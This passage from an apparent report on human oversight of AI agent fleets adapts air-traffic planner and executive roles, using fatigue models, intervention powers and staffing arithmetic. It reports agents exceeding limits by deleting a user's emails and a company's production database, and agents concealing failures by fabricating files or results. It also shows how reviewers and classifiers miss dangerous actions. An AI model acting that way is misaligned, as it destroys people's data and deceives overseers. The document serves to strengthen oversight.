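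This change took the planner far longer than the 2.5 minutes the load formula allows for an average infrastructure item. The resubmission and the escalation after the rehearsal each count as another item. A fleet with many changes like this one needs a higher figure for screening time.

### Why the planner should not escalate everything

A planner's caution can backfire if they send the executive anything that looks slightly risky. Turan (2026) modelled why in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, starting from 125 actions that a coding agent might take, such as installing a package or deploying software to a test server. Turan chose mostly hard cases and labelled them by hand: 42 were safe, 52 needed approval and 31 should have been blocked.

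Turan then had a language model label the same actions in the role of three reviewers, one cautious, one pragmatic and one strict about compliance. Their agreement was 0.52, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is complete agreement. The pragmatic reviewer called 87 of the actions safe, and the cautious one only 45. Because the reviewers were AI personas, the figure does not measure how much human experts would disagree. It still suggests that reviewers will sort actions inconsistently when categories rely on words like "risky", so each fleet should define its levels of harm in minutes, money or records.

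In the fatigue model, an automatic guard gives each action a risk score. Actions below a threshold go ahead, and the rest go to a human reviewer, who starts out perfectly reliable and gets worse after a certain number of reviews, the reviewer's capacity:

Reliability = 1 − 0.02 × (reviews so far − capacity)

Reliability stays at 1 until the reviewer reaches capacity and never falls below 0.2. With a capacity of 25, the reviewer catches every dangerous action in the first 25 reviews, 60% at the 45th review, and 20% from the 65th onwards.

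Dangerous actions can therefore get through if the guard escalates too little, because they run without review, or too much, because the tired reviewer approves them. Turan varied the threshold to find the escalation rate that let the fewest dangerous actions through.

| Reviewer's capacity | Best escalation rate | Dangerous actions that get through at that rate | Dangerous actions that get through if everything is escalated |
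|---|---|---|---|
| 10 reviews | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 reviews | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 reviews | 72% | 22% | 39% |

The set contains 83 dangerous actions, which either needed approval or should have been blocked. At a capacity of 25, about 35 of them get through at the best escalation rate, and about 47 get through when the guard escalates everything.

Turan assumed the fatigue curve rather than fitting it to data from real reviewers. The main result, that escalating all work is worse than escalating some of it, follows from that assumption, as Turan acknowledges. The percentages are high partly because the guard performed poorly on a deliberately hard set. The curve also has no term for recovery, so the model can't show how much a break or a change of position would help. The model is best read as a worked-out argument for the sorting rule. A company would need its own records to find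 its reviewers' capacity.

The model also implies a drawback to pre-screening, which protects the executive partly by moving repetitive review, and the fatigue it causes, to the planner. The code fleet's planner screens 24 items an hour and the refund planner screens 30, so either would reach a capacity of 25 in about an hour. The code fleet's executive would take four hours.

The best way to reduce the planner's workload is to send the planner fewer items. The sorting rule lets software clear many of them, because harmless, reversible actions seem to be common. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions between people and agents. It found that most agent actions on the company's public API were low-risk and reversible, according to a summary posted by CFA UK, an association of investment professionals. Nearly half of that activity was software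 engineering, so the share of such actions may be quite different in a fleet that handles payments or servers.

### A person, an AI screener, or both

A human planner can know things nobody has written down, for example that the finance department closes its books tonight. But people are slow and get tired, and their attention is already the bottleneck at Anthropic.

An AI screener could take over the planner's job entirely. The most developed version comes from medicine. In *Tiered Agentic Oversight* (Kim, Jeong and colleagues, 2025), AI agents review cases in three tiers, modelled on how nurses, physicians and specialists share work. Tier 1 quickly screens cases for obvious risks, Tier 2 reviews them in depth within a speciality, and Tier 3 resolves the complex or critical ones.

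Each agent reports a risk level from low to critical, its confidence, its reasoning and whether it recommends escalation. Either one agent's recommendation or a joint decision by the agents in a tier is enough to propose escalating a case. The tier above can then accept the case or send it back with comments. A separate agent reads all the opinions and makes the final assessment. The executive should also be able to send an escalation back, for instance when it lacks evidence that the planner could get in a minute.

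Kim and colleagues report that the system beat the other methods on four of five medical safety tests. Using Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, it scored 62.0% on a test of triage decisions (who should get care first), compared with 57.1% for the next-best method. On prompts meant to provoke unsafe or false medical answers, it responded appropriately 64.6% of the time, compared with 60.6% for a method in which several models debate. That last gain was about as large as the spread in the system's own results, so it is less certain than the ranking implies.

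The experiments on individual tiers are more useful for staffing. Safety fell most when the researchers removed Tier 1, though this may be partly because Tier 1 had three agents and Tier 3 had only one. Putting the strongest models in the lowest tier worked almost as well as using them everywhere, and better than saving them for the top. If the pattern carries over to people, a company should assign screening to its most experienced staff rather than its least experienced, because mistakes at that stage affect what everyone else sees.

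The system also requested human review more often when its agents were confident. The agents had rated most cases with confidence above 0.9 as high or critical risk. This fits the sorting rule, which sends an item with large possible harm to the executive even when the planner is sure.

Six doctors tested the system on 20 triage scenarios, deciding each case themselves before seeing and rating the system's reasoning and recommendation. Kim and colleagues report that adding the doctors' feedback raised the system's accuracy from 40% to 60%, or four more correct answers out of 20. The doctors' average ratings were moderately reliable (0.61) on whether human review had been necessary, but poorly reliable (0.26) on whether the final recommendation was appropriate. The doctors showed no agreement (−0.10) on whether the system had dealt with the main safety risks. The study supports bringing in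 people for selected cases, but it is too small to show how much they help. It also tested answers to medical questions, whereas a planner for agents screens actions.

AI screening is cheap but unreliable on hard cases. In a small test with the lighter Gemini 2.0 Flash, the three-tier system took about 19 seconds and cost about a tenth of a US cent per case. Turan's automatic guard, which combined fixed rules with a language model's risk scores, could catch every dangerous action only by also flagging nearly all the safe ones. A stronger model did slightly better. A screener that uses the same model as the agents may also make the same errors.

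For most fleets, a human planner supported by an AI screener seems best. The screener looks up the system's actual state, finds overlaps with other agents' plans, drafts the escalation package and suggests how to sort the item. It can clear small, reversible items without asking. For everything else, it can raise the level of concern but never lower it, so a screener error is more likely to waste the planner's time than to release something dangerous.

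Software may save the planner less time than managers expect, because it clears the easiest items first. Suppose it clears half of the code fleet's 24 items an hour, and the remaining 12 take the planner 1.5 minutes each instead of one. The planner's load falls from 24 minutes an hour to 18, a drop of only a quarter.

A planner supported by software may also start to agree with it out of habit, and could lose the skill of screening without it. Bengio and colleagues cite work in which Google DeepMind anticipates attackers exploiting this kind of trust with harmless-looking summaries. Kim and colleagues had the doctors in their study decide before seeing the machine's answer, and a company could ask planners to do the same for some items each shift. This would take extra minutes, but it would show how often the planner and the software agree independently.

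### When the planner clears the wrong item

If the planner wrongly clears an item, the executive may never see it. Security operations centres, which monitor an organisation's computers for intrusions, often have the same weakness because first-line analysts sort the alerts and their senior colleagues mostly see the ones they pass on. Turan describes fatigue among these analysts as well established.

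The comparison with aviation is weakest here. An executive controller sees every aircraft in the sector on radar, including those the planner thought would cause no trouble, but an agent's plan leaves the queue once the planner clears it, so the executive doesn't see it.

A short calculation shows when screening is worth that risk. Suppose the planner wrongly clears 10% of dangerous items, and the executive misses 5% of those that arrive. The share that gets past both people is:

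10% + (90% × 5%) = 14.5%

Screening therefore reduces the danger only if an executive handling every item alone would miss more than 14.5%. These error rates are invented, but a company can make the same comparison with its own.

Screening probably passes this test for the code and refund fleets, because an executive working alone could not get through all their items. The infrastructure fleet is a closer call. It submits only six items an hour, so a person who did nothing else could spend seven minutes on each and stay within the working limit. The formula allows eight minutes for a decision. For this fleet, the planner helps mainly by preparing the work early, as with the failed backup. Filtering matters less, and the company could escalate most infrastructure items without overwhelming anyone.

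The company can also make the planner's errors easier to catch. Each cleared item should stay on the executive's screen as a line with the planner's reason and a button to reopen it. Automatic checks should keep running after clearance and stop the agent if it breaks one of the conditions. Someone other than the planner should review a sample of cleared items, because otherwise nobody will know whether the true error rate is 1% or 10%.

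### Rules instead of approvals

Brandwine goes further, doubting that people can do this kind of work well for long, however a company divides it. He compares it to an emergency room, where a nurse responds to every alarm on the first day but becomes less disciplined after weeks of false alarms and eventually misses a real emergency. He argues that people who approve agents' actions also lose discipline, and quickly. Amazon prefers automated limits on what agents can do, and it holds the person who deployed an agent responsible for the result. Each agent has its own identity in the logs, so staff can see what it did and on whose behalf.

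Other companies share much of this view. Microsoft has told the US government that only uncertain or higher-impact actions should go to human reviewers, according to Bengio and colleagues, and Anthropic and Perplexity have both named approval fatigue as a core vulnerability. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports Anthropic's argument that requiring approval for every action adds friction without necessarily improving safety.

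Brandwine is probably right about routine approvals, although he offers experience rather than data. A rule against deleting live databases works just as well on the thousandth request as on the first, and it acts faster than any person could. The proposal therefore puts automatic checks before the planner.

Fixed rules are weaker against mistakes that nobody foresaw. The plan to upgrade the refund database broke no rule, yet it relied on a failed backup and would have interrupted other agents. The company could write a rule against each problem, but only after somebody had noticed it. Brandwine's example of an agent that keeps looking for another route shows the same limit, because the agent may find a route made up entirely of permitted steps. The Next Web notes that none of Amazon's layers is foolproof.

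Amazon itself still requires human approval. Earlier in 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping site, the company began requiring a senior engineer to sign off on every AI-assisted code change by junior and mid-level engineers, according to The Decoder's *Amazon makes senior engineers the human filter for AI-generated code*. The rule shows what Amazon thought necessary at the time, but it isn't evidence that the sign-offs worked.

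Amazon also disputed how much AI had to do with those outages. According to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*, Amazon said that only one incident involved AI tools directly, and that it happened because an engineer followed bad advice that an agent had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. If so, stricter permissions for the agent would not have prevented the incident, because a person made the change. A planner who checked the advice against the real system might have caught the mistake.

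The planner's records can also show where a new rule would help. If the planner has returned ten plans because the latest backup had failed, the company should require a recent, successful backup and have software check for it, so the planner no longer has to.

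## The executive: watching live work and intervening

A planner judges what an agent intends to do, and the executive deals with what it is actually doing. The agent's work may differ from the plan because a server fails, a customer changes an order or the agent misunderstands its instructions. Between decisions on escalated items, the executive watches live work across the supervision area and steps in when something goes wrong. The proposal gives the executive six powers, listed here from mildest to most forceful.

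| Power | When to use it | State it leaves behind | How to confirm it took effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ask | The agent's reasons are unclear, and its next steps are easy to undo | The agent may keep working while it answers | Compare the answer with the log of its actions |
| Redirect | The task is right, but the method is wrong or the agent lacks a fact | Earlier work stays in place, including any mistakes | The next few actions in the log follow the new instruction |
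| Narrow permissions | The work can go on without one unsafe kind of action | The agent runs with less access and may look for another route | A harmless test request under the agent's identity fails |
| Pause | The executive doesn't yet understand what is happening, or the work is colliding with something else | A half-finished task, perhaps with files or servers still locked | The log shows no new actions by the agent or its helpers |
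| Stop | The task itself is wrong, or the agent ignores instructions | Unfinished work, and the agent's knowledge of the task may be gone | The host machine shows that the program has ended, and its credentials no longer work |
| Reverse | A change has done harm, and the way back is still open | The earlier state, minus any good work done since; effects outside the system remain | Check the restored data directly |

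The executive should normally use the mildest power that will work in time. Reversing an agent's work should come last because it also changes a live system and can wipe out good work along with bad. The executive should pause the agent before reversing its work, or the agent may find the work missing and do it again.

Asking and redirecting work only if the agent reads a message and acts on it, but a stop must work even if the agent does neither. In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment at Meta, watched an OpenClaw agent delete emails from her inbox although she had told it to confirm before acting. PC Gamer quotes her as saying that she couldn't stop it from her phone and had to run to the computer that hosted it. By her account, summarised in the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* (2026), the agent had lost her instruction during context compaction, when software shortens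 a long conversation so that it fits the model's limit. A stop button should therefore end the program or cancel its credentials from outside the conversation.

### Changing the planner's plan

An executive in air traffic control may change the planner's plan because the executive has newer information, as when IVB995 turned out to be climbing fast enough for a higher level. According to SKYbrary, the executive's duties include telling the planner about any significant situation the planner may have missed, for example while on the phone.

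With agents, the executive has to tell the planner because other people's work depends on the plan. Suppose the upgrade of the refund database starts at 22:30 and runs slowly. At 22:40 the executive sees that it will not finish until 23:05. The new version looks sound, so the executive would like to let it run, but tells the planner first. The planner phones the refund area and learns that its agents must restart by 22:50 to send that night's refunds before midnight. Going back to the old database takes ten minutes, so the executive starts at once. Without the planner, the executive would have let the upgrade run, and customers' refunds would have gone out later than promised. The planner then returns any other plan that relied on the new version.

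If there is no time to talk, the executive acts and tells the planner afterwards. Similarly, when an aircraft makes an emergency descent, the air traffic controller immediately moves other flights out of its way, according to SKYbrary, and some of the calls can wait.

### Nine changes in ninety seconds

An executive who watches an agent closely will still be late. Suppose an agent starts writing the wrong currency into customer records, one record every 10 seconds. The executive takes 30 seconds to notice, 40 to understand the problem and 20 to decide what to do:

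Changes before the executive acts = reaction time / time between changes = 90 / 10 = 9

These figures are illustrative and fairly kind to the executive, who happens to be looking at the right agent.

| Situation | Seconds before the executive acts | Changes made by then |
|---|---|---|
| The executive is watching this agent | 90 | 9 |
| The executive has just begun a four-minute decision about another agent | 330 | 33 |
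| Ten copies of the agent make the same mistake at once | 90 | 90 |
| The executive pauses the agent on noticing, then works out what is wrong | 30 | 3 |

The last row suggests that executives should be trained to pause before they try to understand the problem, wherever a pause is safe. In this example, doing so prevents six of the nine changes.

Some failures finish before an executive can intervene. The OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026) reports that in April 2026 a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a rental management platform, and all its backups in nine seconds, and that the outage lasted 30 hours. Tom's Hardware's *Claude-powered AI coding agent deletes entire company database in 9 seconds*, relying on a public post by PocketOS's founder, adds that a cloud provider's software wiped the backups after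 the agent deleted the main database. Even a skilled executive who took 30 seconds to notice the problem could not have stopped the deletion.

In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge similarly divided failures in industrial plants by speed. Operators can shut a process down by hand if it can safely run for several minutes while they work out what is happening. For somewhat faster failures, they can gain time with responses they have practised until they need no thought. Failures that develop within a few seconds need a reliable automatic response, whatever it costs. She concluded that nobody should build the plant if such a response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable.

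A company can apply this to agents by setting a rule for holds. A hold makes an action wait until an automatic rule or a person releases it. An action needs a hold if doing it once could cause serious harm that staff cannot undo. It also needs one if each action does little harm but an agent could repeat it enough times to cause serious harm before the executive can react. One wrong refund of 20 euros is a nuisance, but 33 of them cost 660 euros, and staff have to write to each customer about the mistake.

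| Fleet | Hold beforehand | Watch, and reverse if needed |
|---|---|---|
| Code maintenance | Releasing code to customers; deleting the only copy of anything | Edits and tests on a separate copy of the code |
| Refunds | Sending money or messages | Drafting refunds and replies |
| Infrastructure | Deleting data or backups; changing a live database; widening anyone's access | Starting test servers; adding spare capacity |

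A short delay can move an action from the middle column to the right-hand one. For example, a ten-minute hold on refunds gives the executive time to cancel a bad batch before the money leaves, even after 330 seconds of inattention.

Most holds need automatic release, and the executive should see only those that no rule can settle. Agents act so fast that even a small share of risky actions adds up. Anthropic estimated that 0.8% of the agent actions it sampled on its public API were irreversible, such as an email to a customer. At that rate, 30 agents that each take one action every 10 seconds would produce about 86 irreversible actions an hour, far more than the six decisions an hour that Fleet A's executive makes in the illustrative plan.

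Published material may not show where an agent product allows a hold. In *When Agents Act Unwatched*, Shi and DiFranzo (2026) examined 63 public documents about agents, mostly research papers. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what agents did, but only six clearly showed where checkpoints were placed and only two a means of recovery. Shi and DiFranzo chose documents rich in technical detail and looked only at public material, so products may have controls that aren't publicly described. They also note that a checkpoint after a payment or a sent message comes too late, and that restoring a code repository does not unsend a message. A company buying an agent product should ask the vendor to demonstrate a hold and a reversal.

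### Keeping enough understanding to intervene

The 40 seconds for understanding assume that the executive already knows roughly what the fleet is doing. Human-factors researchers call this knowledge situation awareness. Bainbridge observed that operators keep in mind mostly predictions and decisions that will be useful later, and few raw readings. Building this awareness takes time, so operators who controlled plants by hand might come in 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. Someone called in to handle an emergency without that preparation has to act on minimal information.

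A controller can see an aircraft's position and height within a second or two. An executive can't see at a glance that an agent has misunderstood its task, so the executive's screen has to be more selective. For each agent, it should show the current task, the most recent changes, and the next irreversible step with its expected time. The last item matters most because it shows how long the executive has to intervene. For example, an agent that will email 400 customers in six minutes needs attention before one that will spend an hour working on a test copy.

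The recent changes shown to the executive should include failed attempts. Bainbridge warned that automatic control can hide a fault by compensating for it until the trend is out of control. An agent that retries a failing command 15 times and then finds a workaround may report success, leaving the retries as the only sign of trouble.

The information on the screen should come from logs instead of the agent's own account, like the evidence in an escalation. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* cites research in which agents concealed failures by fabricating files or giving unsupported results. It also cites a study of experienced developers who treated an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assumed code was correct if it passed its tests.

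Even with a good screen, the executive gets a distorted picture, because the items that arrive for a decision are the unusual ones. The executive therefore needs to inspect some ordinary work too, such as items the planner cleared. In the illustrative code fleet, the planner clears up to 18 items an hour. Reading three of them at four minutes each would add 12 minutes to the executive's 24 minutes of decisions, bringing the total to 36, which is still below the working limit. The executive should read the changes themselves and write down a judgement before looking at the planner's reason. A tick-box form would achieve less, because people can fill one in without paying attention. Bainbridge noted that people keeping plant logs can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

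The executive can't make up for the missing attention by staring at the screen. Bainbridge cited experiments from around 1950 in which even highly motivated people could not keep up effective visual attention for more than about half an hour when little was happening. She concluded that automatic alarms must detect rare abnormalities. Someone must then check that the alarms work, which is another reason to look at ordinary items. If the executive finds a serious fault that set off no alarm, the alarms have a fault too.

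### How people supervise agents as they gain experience

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice*, published in February 2026, shows how supervision habits change with experience among users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. At the time of the study, Claude Code asked for approval before each action by default, but users could approve everything automatically. People with fewer than 50 sessions did so in about 20% of sessions, and by 750 sessions the share had passed 40%. More experienced users also interrupted Claude more often, in about 9% of turns (stretches of work from when Claude starts until it stops), compared with 5% for users with about 10 sessions.

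Anthropic interprets this as people changing strategy, from approving each step to watching and stepping in when needed. Their reasons for interrupting partly support this. About a third of interruptions supplied missing technical context or corrections, and 17% came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much. On the proposal's scale, most of these would be requests to redirect or pause. Claude also stopped to ask for clarification more often than people interrupted it, and did so more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, so people don't have to spot every problem themselves.

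The study can't show whether this way of supervising is safer. The data show when a user interrupted, but not whether the interruption came in time or how many other turns needed one. If users interrupted 9% of turns and 12% needed it, they were doing fairly well, but if 40% needed it, they were missing most of the trouble. The rate could rise because users' instincts have sharpened, or equally, as Anthropic acknowledges, because their tasks have become harder. Among the company's own staff, however, interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December while success on the hardest tasks doubled. Anthropic takes both trends as encouraging and may be right, but if a rise and a fall can both be good signs, the number of interventions alone is weak evidence about safety.

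The comparison also mixes light and heavy users, who may have supervised differently from the start. It covers people who signed up after 19 September 2025, so anyone with 750 sessions by publication had averaged about five a day. Anthropic adds that software is unusually easy to test and review before release, and that the shift may be slower in fields where checking the work takes as much expertise as doing it.

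The median turn lasted about 45 seconds, so most turns would end before the executive in the example, who takes 90 seconds to react, could interrupt them. Watching makes more sense for the rare long turns. The longest one in a thousand turns grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026.

### How supervising agents may weaken the supervisor

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a later experiment on whether people catch dangerous actions. The company hired 1,053 testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission prompt showed a clearly dangerous command, and 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% among testers who saw the command early in a session and about 5% among those who had already seen 50 or more prompts. Anthropic's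 automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands.

Anthropic had an interest in the outcome because it published these results to justify switching customers to the classifier. The testers worked in an artificial environment with nothing of their own at stake, so executives responsible for live servers would probably do better. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the drop from 17% to 5% is between different people, and those with long sessions may have been less careful to begin with. The low initial detection rate is harder to explain away. Most testers missed the danger even when they were fresh, whereas Turan's fatigue model assumed that reviewers start out perfect.

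*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, a position paper by Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi from August 2026, argues that the problem gets worse over months as well as hours. People who supervise agents stop doing the underlying work, so they lose the skill to judge it. When agents rarely need help, supervisors have little reason to stay alert and drift into approving by habit. The paper also describes a possible feedback loop. If developers treat approvals as a sign of success when they train the next model, approvals from tired reviewers will teach it to produce confident summaries that are easy to approve.

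This argument comes mainly from Bainbridge. She saw two ironies in the view that operators are unreliable and that designers should eliminate them. Designers' errors can be a major source of operating problems, and operators still have to do the tasks that nobody knew how to automate. She also described studies in which experienced operators moved a process to a new level with a few smooth actions, while inexperienced ones made it swing back and forth around the target. Automation takes away the daily practice that keeps operators skilled, so after long enough at a monitoring desk, an experienced operator may perform like an inexperienced one. Yet operators take over when something has already gone wrong and the job demands more skill than usual. Bainbridge also reported a concern that early automated plants relied on the skills of former manual operators, which their successors would never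 acquire.

Software companies may be in the same position now. Their current reviewers learned to program without agents, and the next generation may not.

Mitchell and colleagues' evidence is suggestive but mostly indirect. It includes research on loss of skill after sustained use of AI, accounts by developers who find approving agents' work stultifying, and an early brain-activity study of people who wrote essays with a chatbot. None of this measures how supervising a fleet for a year affects a professional. The feedback loop is a hypothesis, as Mitchell and colleagues say.

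Mitchell and colleagues also answer the objection that people will adapt to agents as they did to search engines. They reply that a search engine returns results for a person to judge, while an agent takes actions that a person must authorise as the plan unfolds. They add that agents change faster than people can adjust. Anthropic's usage data fit either view. Experienced users interrupted agents more often, which looks like adaptation, but they also approved more actions without looking, which could be complacency. Mitchell and colleagues argue that better explanations won't solve the problem, because people need the same weakened judgement to evaluate an explanation, and a fluent one can make them trust the agent more.

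Their remedies aim at different parts of the problem:

- Reviewers record their own decision before they see the agent's recommendation, or answer a question such as which assumption an approval rests on.
- The company plants known errors in agents' output, and a reviewer who misses them takes a break, rotates or retrains.
- Staff take enforced breaks, rotate between tasks, and regularly do the underlying work without AI.
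- Auditors compare agents' summaries with the raw logs.
- Reviewers don't benefit from approving an item and have no targets for volume.

Software can also check for signs of fatigue, such as review times that fall while approval rates stay the same. Mitchell and colleagues warn that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could misuse the data to judge performance. Planted errors carry the risk that reviewers will stop trusting the system, which is why Bainbridge thought it a mistake to make a system fail more often just to keep operators awake. Telling reviewers that some errors are planted, and revealing each one soon afterwards, should reduce that risk.

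### Would rotation, practice and time limits be enough?

Time limits address fatigue within a shift, and an executive for agents could take breaks as often as controllers do. But if the testers' results apply here, a break would at best return people to how they performed early in a session, when they refused one dangerous command in six.

Frequent rotation conflicts with the need to build up a picture of the work. The vigilance experiments suggest moving people after about half an hour of quiet watching, but the operators Bainbridge described needed 15 to 30 minutes to get a feel for the process. With 30-minute spells, an executive would spend at least half of each one catching up. The same preparation would take up an eighth to a quarter of a two-hour spell, and a relief briefing during the outgoing executive's last minutes could cover part of it. The longer spell is sensible only if alarms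 replace the quiet watching and the executive has decisions and inspections to work on.

Rotating between two supervising jobs also doesn't maintain the underlying skill, because an executive who swaps places with the planner every two hours still never writes code. Bainbridge suggested that operators take hands-on control for a short period each shift, or practise on a simulator if that isn't feasible. If each person spends one hour of an eight-hour shift working without agents, the company needs about 14% more staff to cover the same positions. Regular practice is the only one of the three remedies that could preserve expertise for years, but a busy manager would probably cut it first.

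Executives need to practise intervening as well. They could use a test fleet to rehearse pausing agents, confirming that the helpers have stopped and restoring a database from backup. Simulators can't reproduce faults that nobody has imagined, so Bainbridge recommended teaching general strategies instead of a response for each fault. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then rely on them to provide intelligence. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that variation in how people work is an asset that many safety measures depend on. Drills should therefore include some problems without a prepared answer.

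The three remedies could slow the loss of skill and attention, but Mitchell and colleagues draw them largely from research on other kinds of automation, so how well they would work for agent supervisors is unknown. The remedies also do not make the executive any faster, so fast, harmful actions need holds.

The kind of decision an executive makes may affect alertness as much as the length of the shift. Anthropic reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of prompts about single actions but reject 39% of the plans Claude presents. The rejections don't measure errors caught, since a user may only have wanted something different, but the difference suggests that people engage more with a whole plan than with individual commands. An executive who decides on a few prepared packages an hour may therefore stay more alert than one who clicks through a stream of commands. Anthropic still advises people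 to review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, even when its classifier is on.

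## Choosing how to pair planners and executives

The load formula gives the minutes of screening and deciding each fleet needs, and a company can divide those minutes among its staff in several ways. One person can do both jobs, or a planner and an executive can work as a pair, as most controllers do. One planner can also serve two executives. Or a pool of generalists can share a queue, with whoever is free screening or deciding the next item.

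| Arrangement | What it protects | Coordination it adds | When it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person in both roles | Knowledge of the work, because whoever approved a plan also watches it | None within the area | During a long decision nobody screens or watches, and nobody else sees a wrong clearance |
| One planner, one executive | The executive's attention, and the chance of a second opinion | A conversation each time a plan changes | One of the two has too much work while the other has time to spare |
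| One planner, two executives | Both executives' attention, and a single view of both areas | The planner answers to two people, who may call at once | Screening takes about as long as deciding |
| Pool of generalists | Short queues | Written background with every item | Items depend on what happened earlier, or someone has to watch an agent for a while |

### The saving comes from screening

In the illustrative company's busiest hour, making a full decision on every item from the three fleets without pre-screening would take 264 minutes of work. With a working limit of 42 minutes per person, that would require seven people. Pre-screening reduces the total to 123 minutes, with 63 for screening and 60 for decisions, which three people can handle if they can share the work freely.

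| Arrangement | People | Minutes of work per person |
|---|---|---|
| No screening, a full decision on every item | 7 | 38 |
| One person in both roles | 3 | 41 to 42 |
| Pool of generalists | 3 | 41 |
| Two pairs | 4 | 27, 27, 42 and 39 |
| One planner, two executives | 3 | 69 for the planner, 27 and 39 for the executives |

The two pairs divide the fleets into Area 1 (code maintenance) and Area 2 (refunds and infrastructure). Only the last two rows include coordination time, which is three minutes an hour for each person in a pair and six for a planner with two executives.

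Three people who each screened items and then decided the difficult ones would save just as much as pairs do, so pairing doesn't explain the drop from seven people to three. Code maintenance alone needs 48 minutes, which is too much for one person, but the three could cover all the fleets if the refund supervisor took over three code agents and the infrastructure supervisor took one.

The pairs need a fourth person, but the difference is smaller than it looks, because three people with 41 minutes of work each have only one minute left to talk to one another. If they also needed three minutes to talk, they would each have 44 minutes of work, and the company would have to add someone anyway.

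The 264-minute figure probably overstates the benefit of screening, because it is calculated as if routine items took as long to decide as escalated ones. Routine items are usually easier. If they took half as long, deciding every item in full would take 162 minutes and four people, so screening would save one person instead of four. If they took less than about 31% as long, screening would save no time. A company should time some full decisions on routine items before it builds a planner's job around avoiding them.

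### What the fourth person buys

The usual argument for pairing a planner with an executive is that it protects the executive's attention. If three people each did both jobs, whoever had to handle a sudden failure would already be busy with another item about 68% of the time. With pairing, the executive is busy only 45% of the time in Area 1 but 65% in Area 2, which includes infrastructure, so pairing helps Area 2 much less.

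However, most of this gain comes from having a fourth person. Four people who each did both jobs, with the same allowance for coordination, would be busy 56% of the time, about the average for the two executives. Pairing does reduce how often the executives are interrupted, which matters because they are supposed to watch live work between decisions. The three fleets produce 60 items to screen and 12 decisions an hour, so each of the four generalists would have 18 tasks an hour, or about one every three minutes, while each executive in a pair has six.

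But pairs waste some capacity. In the example, the two people in Area 1 have 30 minutes to spare between them, while the planner in Area 2 is exactly at the limit. If refund agents submitted 10% more items, that planner would exceed the limit, and the pair in Area 1 could help only if they knew the refund work.

A pool avoids this problem. Under the same queueing assumptions as before, if each person is busy 70% of the hour, the average wait falls from 9.3 minutes for one person working alone to 3.8 for two people sharing a queue and 2.2 for three. The calculation assumes that anyone in the pool can decide any item equally fast, which is hard to achieve.

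### One planner for two executives

In the example, a single planner for all three fleets would have 69 minutes of work every hour. Automatic checks would have to remove more than 40% of the screening before one planner could cover all three.

Sharing one planner between two executives suits work that is quick to screen and slow to decide. If the company had two infrastructure fleets, each the size of Fleet C, screening would take 30 minutes in total and decisions 48. Including coordination, one planner with 36 minutes of work could serve two executives with 27 minutes each. Two planner-executive pairs would need four people for the same work instead of three.

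The SESAR Joint Undertaking's *Final Project Report* (2015) describes a full-scale simulation exercise with eight controllers from London's area control centre. They worked in teams of one planner and two executives, trying several combinations of nine busy sectors. Each executive kept a separate sector, and flights crossing between the two sectors still needed an agreed height at the boundary. The teams handled high levels of traffic satisfactorily, but the report gives no workload scores, so it is hard to tell how close the planners came to their limit.

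The result also depended on software. The controllers had London's existing tactical tools, plus new ones that helped the planner find conflicts and agree flights' entry and exit heights. The report calls the demands on these tools onerous. They must catch real conflicts, since missing one is dangerous, without raising so many false alarms that they waste the planner's time. They must also alert the right person, which means matching the software to each sector's procedures. An AI screener for agent plans would face the same demands without the decades of work on predicting flight paths that these tools build on.

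There is less evidence for teams with more than two executives per planner. The project expected that three or four might be feasible in some airspace, but ran out of time to test this. It warned that the planner's coordination work would become unsustainable unless standing agreements settled most of it in advance. For larger teams it proposed a different design, Collaborative Control, which removes some of the negotiation at internal boundaries. Controllers first tried this around a table in Barcelona in December 2013, with three executives, one planner and model aircraft on a map. Two experts stood in for the computer by writing conflict predictions on whiteboards. Another *Final Project Report* (SESAR Joint Undertaking, 2015) describes the first real-time simulation of Collaborative Control with working software. The controllers thought that one planner could support several executives,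 but the researchers collected only qualitative results.

A related trial put a planner outside the sector teams to look up to two hours ahead for traffic that would overload them. This planner sent proposals to the controllers' screens, whereas under the older paper method a traffic manager had stood beside them waiting for an answer. Controllers said the new arrangement let them manage their time better. A planner shared between two executives overseeing agents could likewise queue non-urgent questions, so that neither executive has to interrupt a decision to answer them.

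The partnership's later summary, SESAR Joint Undertaking's *A new multi-sector planner position improves task sharing*, reports that the design for up to two executives reduced total working hours and maintained safety. It adds that the planner can move the boundary between the two sectors to balance the work, but that the arrangement doesn't suit every sector at every level of traffic. The eATM Portal's *Multi-Sector Planning En-route*, which sets out the European plan for adopting the arrangement, says the lower workload "might be translated in marginal capacity gains". Adoption is voluntary and was slow at least until 2022. According to the ATM Master Plan (2022), only Ireland was putting the arrangement into practice and was halfway through, while six other countries planned to.

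### Waymo's pool of remote assistants

The robotaxi company Waymo has the best-documented pool of people supervising machines. Its *Advice, not control* (2026) reports that about 70 remote assistants were on duty worldwide at any given time in February 2026, for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles. A letter to US senator Edward Markey, signed for Waymo by Ryan McNamara (2026), confirms the figures and explains how the pool works.

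When a car meets something ambiguous, such as an obstacle in its lane, it requests advice. Software assigns the request to a free assistant certified for that type of question. The assistant offers advice, usually within seconds, and returns to the pool. The car may reject the advice, and it has usually settled the question itself before anyone answers. Nobody watches a particular car or group of cars.

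Waymo has a separate Event Response Team, made up of its most experienced assistants, for longer and messier cases. They deal with collisions, talk to police and passengers, and arrange towing. The whole team works in the United States, while about half of all the assistants work in the Philippines. Unlike air traffic control, Waymo divides the work by how complicated a case is and assigns nobody to look ahead.

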